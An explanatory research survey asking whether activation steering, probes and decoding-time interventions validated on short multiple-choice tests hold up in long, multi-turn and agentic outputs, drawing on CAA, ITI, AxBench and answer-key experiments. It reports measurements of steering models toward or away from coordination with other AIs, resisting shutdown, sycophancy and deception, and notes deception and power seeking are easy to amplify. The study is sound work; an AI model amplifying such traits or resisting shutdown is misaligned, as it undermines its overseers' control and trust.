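# Do behaviour interventions validated on short answers hold up in long and agentic outputs?

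## The interventions and the short tests used to validate them

A behaviour intervention is a method that changes or detects a behaviour of a language model without retraining it. These behaviours include flattering the user, refusing a request, repeating a common misconception and calling a software tool. The intervention acts while the model runs and doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It therefore takes little compute, and a developer can switch it off.

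The interventions fall into three families. Steering changes the intermediate numbers a model computes before producing its next word. Probing uses those numbers to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Decoding-time methods act on the final scores used to pick the next word.

Researchers first tested many of these interventions on multiple-choice questions or single replies of a few sentences. Models now write long reports and programs, hold conversations over dozens of turns, and use tools as agents. Researchers disagree about whether the short tests are a reliable guide to how the interventions work in these longer tasks. To judge who is right, readers need to know how a model produces text, where each intervention acts in that process, and what the tests score.

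### How a model produces text

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, as a product with one factor per token:

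p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Each factor depends on every token before it.

A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds the result of its computation to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second module works on each token separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that steering papers often use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore involves 32,000 activations.

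Attention heads use two vectors from each earlier token. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value is the information it contributes. These vectors do not change once the model has computed them, so the program stores them in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that steers a model by changing this cache. With any kind of steering, the cache means that an early token can affect later ones both through its identity, which is now part of the text, and through its stored key and value vectors, which the model computed from activations that include whatever steering had added.

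A model producing a long output conditions on its own earlier tokens, so earlier errors can lead to later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with integers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Models did worse at turn 100 when that share was larger, and larger models were no less prone to this. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect for seven open-weight models on hard science questions. When a model that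 had seen wrong answers in its context chose wrongly, more than 75% of its wrong choices repeated one of them.

Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were not affected by their earlier mistakes. But because other models were, we can't assume that a long output is just a series of short ones.

### Steering

The simplest widely used recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from two-option questions. One of them tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction) at the end, and once with the other letter. They record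 the activation at the letter each time, subtract, and average over N questions:

v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at one chosen layer for the two versions of question i. Since the versions differ only in the final letter, most of what the question is about cancels. What remains is the steering vector v, a direction that ought to correspond to the behaviour. To steer, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

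h + αv

at every token after the user's prompt. The coefficient α is the steering strength. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

The same α can make a small change in one layer and a large change in another, because the typical size of activations differs across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of the activation it is added to, which allows a fairer comparison.

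*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITI, which shifts only the attention heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, each by a set number of standard deviations. Principal-component variants, which go back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), replace the average difference with the direction along which the activations, or the differences between pairs, vary most.

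Belitsky and colleagues describe a steered activation spreading in two ways: up through the remaining layers for the same token, and into later tokens that attend to it. On a two-option question, the second path has almost no effect because the answer ends after one letter. In a long reply, the program adds v at each new token, and that token also attends to cached entries that were already steered. Small pushes can then compound into what Belitsky and colleagues call oversteering. Their account of this weakness deserves some caution because they are recommending an alternative, which edits the cache once, after the prompt. The mechanism is real, but how much damage it does at ordinary steering strengths has to be measured.

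### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state. Alain and Bengio proposed the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way of seeing what each layer of a network makes available. For one activation h it computes

P(property) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a learned vector, b a learned constant, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system raises a flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes of this general kind to spot cyberattack requests to Google's models. Since the model has already computed h, the extra cost is tiny. A text has many tokens and hence many values of h, so a probe also needs some rule for combining them,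 such as an average.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. Li and colleagues found that, on the questions they used, probes on a LLaMA model identified true answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced them, and they developed ITI to try to close this gap.

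### Decoding-time methods

A decoding-time method leaves weights and activations alone and alters the next-token probabilities, or the choice among tokens. In its most general form it is any function q that takes the model's distribution at each step and returns another one, from which the program then samples. Many such rules add something to the logits:

p′(token) ∝ exp(s(token) + β · r(token))

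Here s is the model's own logit, r is a bonus or penalty that may depend on the text so far, and β sets the weight of r. The bonus can come from a reward model that scores partial replies. DExperts, which Welleck and colleagues survey, uses two further language models, one tuned towards a trait and one against it, and takes r as the difference between their log-probabilities. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the model's final layer with one of its earlier layers. Temperature divides every logit by a constant.

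Although such a rule never touches an activation directly, it changes which token enters the text, and so every activation after that.

### The ladder of formats

Tests of these methods run from a single letter up to a whole task, and what the tester scores changes along the way.

The shortest test is a two-option question, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The multiple-choice score is the probability or log-odds the model gives to the option that matches the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues average that probability over 50 questions that they did not use to construct v. Li and colleagues use the multiple-choice half of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and check whether the model ranks the true answer first among the candidates.

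Other tests ask for a short free reply, or open-ended answer. Panickssery and colleagues delete the options from their multiple-choice questions, let the model answer in its own words, and use GPT-4 as a judge model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it shows. A model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never states a falsehood, so TruthfulQA's main score for free answers multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Judge models also make errors. Li and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with those of people who graded a sample of answers without knowing which system had written them, and found that the judge had slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness.

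A behaviour can appear in one paragraph of a long text and be gone by the next, and a single rating doesn't show this. Some tests instead measure things a program can count. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) steers models towards shorter mathematical reasoning, then measures the change in the number of reasoning tokens and whether the final answer is still right.

Multi-turn tests check whether an intervention's effect lasts through a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering in 20-turn conversations where later questions depend on earlier ones. A judge rates each reply for the target concept and for fluency, and a reply counts only if it passes on both. The experimenters set the steering strength on the first turn, so the other 19 show whether that strength still works as the conversation gets longer.

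The top level is the tool-using task, which produces a trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Cai and colleagues first score a single decision. Given a request and some tools, the model should call a tool, ask for missing details, or decline because no tool fits. They then supply the missing detail or tool and score whether the model makes the right tool call. In their longest format, the calls run in a simulated environment whose state reflects earlier actions, and success requires both the right decision when a detail or tool is missing and the right outcome.

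For a probe, the rungs describe the probe's input, not the model's output. Kramár and colleagues single out the shift from short to long inputs as hard for existing probe designs.

### What a shift from 27% to 73% means

In a two-option question where A shows the behaviour and B does not, the log-odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), which equals the logit of A minus the logit of B. If the log-odds start at −1, the odds are e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. If steering raises the log-odds to +1, the odds become 2.72 to 1 and the probability rises to 73%, so the behaviour now looks like the model's normal choice.

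In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of answers that accept correction from 0.57 to 0.83. An intervention of the same strength, meant to increase sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), slightly lowered the average probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60.

The 73% describes two logits at one position, so it does not predict what share of sentences or replies will show the behaviour when the same vector is applied at the same strength to a 1,000-token reply. Most of the thousand choices in that reply are between a comma and a full stop, or one noun and another, and the test did not measure how v affects those.

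It did not look at the rest of the vocabulary either. Raj, for instance, computes the probability over the two options alone. If A and B together held 98% of the model's probability before steering and 20% after, with the remainder now on nonsense, the score would still read 73%. And because CAA takes its vector from activations at an answer letter, the shift may partly concern letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) test that possibility in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*

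Short tests can also miss rare errors because they sample few tokens. Suppose steering causes one serious error per 1,000 tokens on average. A test of 50 one-letter answers then has a 95% chance of showing no errors (0.999⁵⁰), compared with 37% for a 1,000-token reply (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues, who use the same formula, show that neither assumption holds in general. A model that corrects its errors will do better than 37%, and one that builds on them may go badly wrong after the first.

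A vector that moves the log-odds by 2 clearly has an effect, and it may work just as well in a long prose reply.

### What it takes to carry over

An effect carries over when it keeps its intended direction and a useful size in the new format, without unacceptable damage to the text or the task. The results of Cai and colleagues for a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, include a failure of each condition. ITI, meant to shorten the model's reasoning, lengthened it by 2.1%. On simple format rules, such as writing only in lowercase, ITI raised compliance from 0.5% to 1.4%, an improvement too small to be useful. Another intervention, which steers along the weight vector of a linear probe, cut reasoning length by 22.8%, but accuracy on the problems dropped from 50.6% to 33.8%.

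Short tests most easily miss the last condition, partly because the experimenter controls it. Panickssery and colleagues saw the text get worse at large values of α, so they restricted the range. Raj chooses the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, subject to a limit on lost accuracy in three general benchmarks, then freezes it and tests it on new questions. In these tests, which were still short, only 37.5% of the chosen non-zero settings kept both their effect and their accuracy with a limit of one percentage point, and 72.7% did with a limit of three. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) similarly argues for judging steering more by whether control stays usable under deployment conditions than by whether it appears on clean prompts.

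Effect sizes are harder to compare because the formats share no unit. Nobody knows how many points on a ten-point rating, or how many completed tool tasks, should correspond to a shift of 2 in log-odds. The definition therefore requires a useful effect size, not the same one, and what counts as useful depends on the job and the alternatives. The obvious alternative is to put the instruction in the prompt. On those format rules, prompting got Llama to comply 90.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the best steering method.

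## Three views on what short tests show

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the short tests. Supporters of the screening view regard them as a quick and sound way to decide which interventions deserve a longer test, though they grant that a multiple-choice score can't settle how an intervention will behave in a long report. Sceptics say short tests mislead because an intervention can pass them and fail as soon as the model writes freely. Supporters of the application view think the model does represent the behaviour as a direction, and that steering fails because people add the vector at the wrong tokens, time or strength, not because the test or the vector is flawed.

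Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) contains some of the sceptics' best evidence and also the clearest defence of multiple-choice testing. Much of the argument relies on results from small, old models, especially Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023.

### Short tests as a screen

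The plainest argument for short tests is that they take less compute. To find the best layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried adding and subtracting the vector at every layer of the model, for each of seven behaviours. With 32 layers and 50 questions per behaviour, that takes 22,400 runs of the model. Replies of 100 tokens would take 2.24 million runs, plus 22,400 ratings by a judge model. The multiple-choice score is also exact, because the same model gives the same logits for the same question every time, and the score doesn't depend on random sampling or a judge model's ratings.

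Tan and colleagues agree that free text is what ultimately matters, but they see no easy way to score it objectively. They defend the multiple-choice score partly because, when they formatted prompts as multiple choice, the two most likely next tokens were consistently the two option labels, so the score covered the tokens the model was most likely to produce. They also argue that once a model has given a letter, the text that follows usually agrees with it. Panickssery and colleagues illustrate this with a question from a Sikh user. Llama 2's reply agreed with the user's faith in detail when they supplied the letter of the sycophantic answer, and defended the value of other spiritual paths when they supplied the other letter. Tan and colleagues infer that the model selects its behaviour at the letter. That is reasonable for text that follows a letter, but a free reply contains no letter,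 and the evidence doesn't show that the model selects its behaviour at any single token there.

The original CAA experiments support the screening view more directly, since Panickssery and colleagues built vectors from answer letters and applied them to free-text replies. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. Multiple-choice figures are average probabilities, and free-text figures are GPT-4's average ratings on a 0-to-10 rubric.

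| Behaviour | Multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | Free text (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring less now to more later) | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct (high ratings mean accepting shutdown) | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
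| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Adding the vector raised the free-text rating for six of the seven behaviours, and subtracting it clearly lowered the rating for five. The direction of the effect therefore mostly carried over to free text, but its size did not. For refusal, the gap between −1 and +1 is 0.47 in multiple choice and 0.02 in free text. For myopic reward, the multiple-choice gap is only 0.33, yet the free-text rating rises from 0.20 to 4.38. Across the seven behaviours, the gaps in the two formats have a rank correlation of about −0.07, which is effectively zero. This evidence is limited because it covers only seven behaviours in one model, and a rating near zero has no room to fall. Tan and colleagues cite this work, among others, for the claim that multiple-choice and free-text behaviour generally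 correlate, but these results support that claim only for the direction of the effect.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same multiple-choice questions. For sycophancy, fine-tuning lowered the free-text rating to zero, whereas steering had raised it. They suggest that steering may generalise better because it works with representations the model already has. But the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out questions, so it had not learned the behaviour in multiple choice either, which weakens the comparison.

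With ITI, the short multiple-choice test understated the effect on free-text answers. Li and colleagues report that ITI doubled the main free-answer score on TruthfulQA for Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. For the original LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions used to fit the intervention, the free-answer score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% and multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 25.9%. The results for Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, imply that its free-text answers became less informative, falling from about 93% to 84% on that measure, because truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%.

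A later comparison examines whether short tests at least pick the right method. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways to compute a steering vector: CAA's average difference, two principal-component variants, and the weights of a linear classifier, which they label ITI. So that only the method varied, they added every vector to the residual stream of Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. For multiple choice, they used separate validation questions to choose among six strengths between 0.5 and 3. For free text, they compared GPT-4's ratings at strengths of +1 and −1.

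They also have a theoretical reason to expect CAA to win. Suppose we want the single vector v that, added to the activations of the unwanted answers, brings them as close as possible to those of the wanted answers. That means minimising the average of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v as the average of h⁺ − h⁻, which is CAA's vector. The proof is sound, but it concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the text the model then writes.

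CAA came first on all seven behaviours in multiple choice and on four of the seven in free text. The classifier recipe came first on the other three, and the principal-component variants never did. The table shows the two leading recipes. One-boxing is an answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a reliable predictor has filled.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, CAA (%) | Multiple choice, classifier (%) | Free-text difference, CAA | Free-text difference, classifier |
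|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 41.7 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 79.5 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 54.0 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 79.2 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 40.3 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 43.1 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 55.8 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

Im and Li conclude that their findings generalise to free text. That is fair for most of the behaviours, but five of CAA's seven free-text differences are below one point on a ten-point scale. For corrigibility, a developer who trusted the multiple-choice ranking would have picked a recipe with less than a third of the other's effect on free text. CAA's refusal ratings were 10 with the vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had measured 4.62 for the same model without steering. If the unsteered rating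 was similar here, steering in either direction roughly doubled the refusal rating.

For the free-text test, Im and Li built new vectors from questions followed by full written answers. Their result is therefore evidence about whether a method for building vectors that works well in one format also works well in the other. It leaves open whether a vector built from answer letters works in prose.

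A short test can still be a useful screen if it passes some interventions that later fail, since the longer test will catch them, but not if it rejects many that would have worked. Results in the original papers are a problem for the screening view on this point. A developer relying on multiple choice would have dropped ITI for LLaMA-7B, which raised the multiple-choice score by only 0.2 points, and CAA for sycophancy, which lowered it. Both had the intended effect in free text. These cases are too few to show how often a short test rejects a good intervention. Estimating that would take many interventions scored in every format, and RealControlBench is a step towards it because it includes several formats.

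### Short tests as misleading

The sceptics' best-known example comes from Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the corrigibility vector and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose the one that authorised the change. When they removed only the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

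One reply in each format, at most 100 tokens long, is thin evidence. Pres and colleagues also gave the model a system prompt ordering it never to let its user change it. Panickssery and colleagues print a reply in which the same model, steered at the same strength and asked the same question, authorises the change. The system prompt may explain the difference, or chance may, since Pres and colleagues sampled their replies at random. The example does show that a vector can overcome a contrary instruction when the model picks a letter but fail to when it writes a paragraph, though it can't show how often this happens.

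Pres and colleagues argue that an evaluation of steering should use open-ended prompts close to the intended use, take account of the model's confidence in the tokens it produces, allow comparison between behaviours, and compare the steered model with an informative baseline. Confidence matters because a single reply can mislead. In one example, they steered the model towards myopia, told it to be farsighted, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but at the deciding word it gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each. Another random draw could have produced the opposite answer, so the reply alone doesn't show that steering failed.

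Pres and colleagues' own test uses 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and the researchers measured how steering changed the rescaled log-likelihood of each. They focused on the quarter of the continuations on which the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour. ITI did well on these, raising the score of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowering that of untruthful ones by 0.08. The corrigibility vector lowered the score of unwanted continuations by 0.04, but it also lowered that of wanted ones by 0.01. The myopia vector also lowered both, although it had produced the largest free-text effect in the original CAA paper. This test is closer to real use than a test of answer letters, but the steered model only scores text that GPT-4 wrote, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that this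 text may not be typical of what Llama writes.

Tan and colleagues object to reporting steering results as averages. They tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the logit gap between the two options as the strength increased. A positive slope means that steering works on that question. Slopes varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative, meaning that adding the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour on those questions. Part of the variation depended on which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the target answer. An average can hide this variation. If steering raises the log-odds by 3 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average gain is 1, even though steering has the opposite of the intended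 effect on half the questions.

In a related result, Im and Li found that adding CAA's vector made the target answer less likely on questions where the unsteered model already preferred it. This happened for all seven behaviours. Both results come from multiple-choice tests, however, and are evidence against averaging across questions. A developer can find such failures without a long test by looking at each question separately.

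Tan and colleagues also found some evidence for the screening view. They built vectors under a default prompt, then applied them after adding instructions for or against the behaviour. Datasets whose vectors steered well under the default prompt tended to steer well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred less well when the new instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people usually steer a model to get something it doesn't normally do.

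By the end of 2024, critics had added that many steering papers either did not measure lost performance or used measures that understated it. They called for tests in multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks. They also observed that vectors that work in one setting tend to work in others, so a few quick checks might be enough to tell whether a vector is good.

The sceptics' case grew stronger when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on free text at scale. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The steered model had to work the concept into its reply to an ordinary instruction. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean:

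score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. Any zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the bridge in every sentence.

Prompting averaged 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and the difference-in-means vector, a close relative of CAA, scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separately labelled features, scored 0.165. The best steering method, at 0.543, was the researchers' own ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and steer a concept. Poorly chosen steering strengths are unlikely to explain the lower steering scores, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

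In AxBench, a linear probe detected whether a passage contained a concept with an AUROC of 0.940, level with the best methods, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.098 when used as a steering vector. Detecting a concept in activations is therefore poor evidence that adding the probe's direction will make the model express it.

Several papers have since responded to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that it underrated sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with their own supervised method, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had itself scored below prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports scores 75% to 151% above the difference-in-means vector. Its method still scores below prompting on AxBench, but in all three models it beats prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests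 of personality traits and emotions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents steering that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. This method beats prompting on two AxBench subsets, one for each Gemma model, though the smaller model's answers become noticeably less relevant.

Other researchers question the benchmark itself. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench took its concepts from sparse-autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and sampled its prompts without designing them to test each concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. So the claim that prompting always beats steering no longer holds, but the finding that a plain average-difference vector does badly in free text has stood up well. AxBench also doesn't show whether its results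 apply to long outputs, because Wu and colleagues stop each reply at 128 tokens, about one paragraph, though they describe the outputs as long-form.

### Blaming the application

Supporters of the application view first cite evidence that the direction matters. Li and colleagues shifted selected attention heads in LLaMA-7B along random directions and along the average difference between true and false answers, at the same nominal strength. The random shift raised the free-answer score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the average difference raised it to 42.3%. Merely disturbing the model would not explain that gap. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) adds that ten examples are enough to find a usable direction. A hundred or more reduce the noise in it, which allows stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent.

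If the direction is sound, the first thing to suspect is the rule for applying it. CAA steers every token of the reply with equal strength. Panickssery and colleagues thought this limited how strongly they could steer, and suggested steering fewer, better-chosen tokens. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) presents related hypotheses that inputs may need very different strengths, and that a large push may disturb unrelated features or move activations outside their normal range. Applying the direction better could fix these problems. The paper also considers that the geometry may change with context, so that a direction learned on some topics fails on others, which changing the timing or strength would not fix.

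Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, offer the most detailed evidence that the damage from steering can come apart from its effect. They study steering that changes an attention head's queries, the vectors that the head compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The head scores token j by the product of the current query q and that token's key kⱼ, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. If steering adds λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength, the gap between the scores of tokens j and m changes by

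λ · r · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d

Attention depends only on such gaps, so this term captures how steering redirects it. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering shifted attention away from those tokens, and the shift grew with steering strength.

Preventing every change in attention also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues instead removed only the parts of r that moved attention from the important tokens to the rest, and only in the heads most prone to this. They kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven. They also report that the model performed more reliably when it had to retrieve information from a long context. The same fix won't transfer directly to CAA, because their derivation relies on steering only the queries, while CAA changes the residual stream,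 which feeds the queries, keys and values.

Researchers can test the application view by taking a vector that works in multiple choice but fails in long outputs, keeping its direction fixed, and varying only the layer, tokens, timing and strength. They would choose the best settings on one group of tasks and try them on another. If the view is right, the effect should return without unacceptable damage, and a random vector of the same length under the same settings should not produce it. If no settings work, the problem is the direction itself.

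Few of the published successes test the original vector unchanged. Luo and colleagues change both the vector and where they apply it, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* replaces the single direction with a richer construction. These methods may be better tools, but their success doesn't show that the original vector was right.

Tan and colleagues ran something close to a partial test on multiple-choice questions. They searched all the layers again for the datasets that steered worst, in case they had used the wrong layer. The best layer hardly changed, and the behaviours stayed hard to steer. They also found negative slopes on some questions, where a larger α pushes the model further from the intended behaviour. A developer would need to know in advance which inputs have this problem, and withhold or reverse the vector for them.

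Two other papers suggest that there is often no direction that represents the target behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training examples pointed the same way, and the paper concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by their geometry. In the most common type, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation points against the steering direction. The paper interprets such an activation as a sign that the model doesn't encode the concept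 for that prompt, but it might equally encode the opposite of the concept, which is the situation steering is supposed to change.

The answer probably differs between behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify. Steering towards complex format rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, often failed. Following such a rule requires the model to plan its syntax, and it is hard to see how a constant push could produce that plan.

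### Where the views part

The three views differ on what a multiple-choice score measures. If Tan and colleagues are right that the model selects a behaviour when it produces the answer letter, a shift in log-odds is a shift in that selection, and the intervention should also have some effect on prose. Sceptics suspect that part of the shift comes from the letters and the question format. Experiments that relabel or remove the options can distinguish between the two explanations.

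The work described so far mostly doesn't test whether an effect persists within one output. Replies of 100 or 128 tokens can show that an effect reaches free text, but not whether it is still there 2,000 tokens later or whether small disturbances have built up by then. The screening view requires the effect to keep its sign over that length, but not its size. On the application view, any fading or build-up should depend on the steering schedule, and a different schedule with the same vector should remove it.

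In a conversation, the context also includes the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. A steering strength that suits the first turn may be too much by the tenth if earlier steering has already moved the conversation towards the behaviour. Projection-aware steering is meant to correct for this by taking into account how far the activation already points along the vector. It can help only if the vector still represents the same behaviour late in the conversation, and sceptics don't think tests on single questions justify that assumption.

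A steered essay is still usable with one clumsy sentence, but in tool use one malformed call can end a task or change a file. An intervention could therefore pass every test of tone and fluency and still be useless to an agent. A small shift in log-odds could also matter a great deal if it affects a single decision about whether to act or ask first. For both reasons, the size of an effect on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to its consequences in tool use.

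Researchers also disagree about whether long tests can decide the matter. Sceptics would rather have a noisy measurement of real use than an exact measurement of something else. But the noise is large enough that detecting a rise in an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding it, takes nearly 400 independent tasks with steering and as many without. Long replies also need judge models, whose errors may depend on length. Supporters of the application view can answer any failure by proposing another schedule, so a long test can count against their view only if they specify in advance which schedules to test and how much damage they would accept.

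## Do multiple-choice gains reflect the behaviour or the answer format?

Part of a multiple-choice gain may come from a preference for the letter that stood for the behaviour when the researchers built the vector, and an ordinary test can't show this. Gao and colleagues separated the letter from the behaviour by changing what the letters meant after building the vector.

### Changing the answer key

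Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The researchers paired scenarios like these and gave them to a model with a fixed answer key, in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They built a CAA vector that pushes from taboo to expected, using activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, for up to 2,048 pairs. Then they froze the vector, layer, position and steering strength.

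Next, they gave the model new scenarios with a different key. For example, A might now stand for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. Adding the vector should then favour A if the vector represents the idea of being expected, but still favour C if it represents the letter.

Let Δs(A) be the change that steering makes to the log-probability of answering A, and likewise for B and C. For this key,

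letter effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

meaning effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

The letter effect is the change in the log-odds of the target answer over the starting answer when the old key determines which letters those are, and the meaning effect is the same change under the new key. Gao and colleagues averaged both effects over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected), and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The letter effect was 3.00 and the meaning effect was −0.33, so steering multiplied the odds of the old target letter over the old starting letter by about 20 (e³) and slightly lowered the odds of the intended meaning.

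Part of the vector's push probably followed the meaning, but it was too weak to outweigh the rest. A push that raised C by 1.5, lowered A by 1.5 and left B unchanged would have the same letter effect of 3.00, but its meaning effect would be −1.5. The measured meaning effect was well above that, at −0.33.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (the original key) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
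| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

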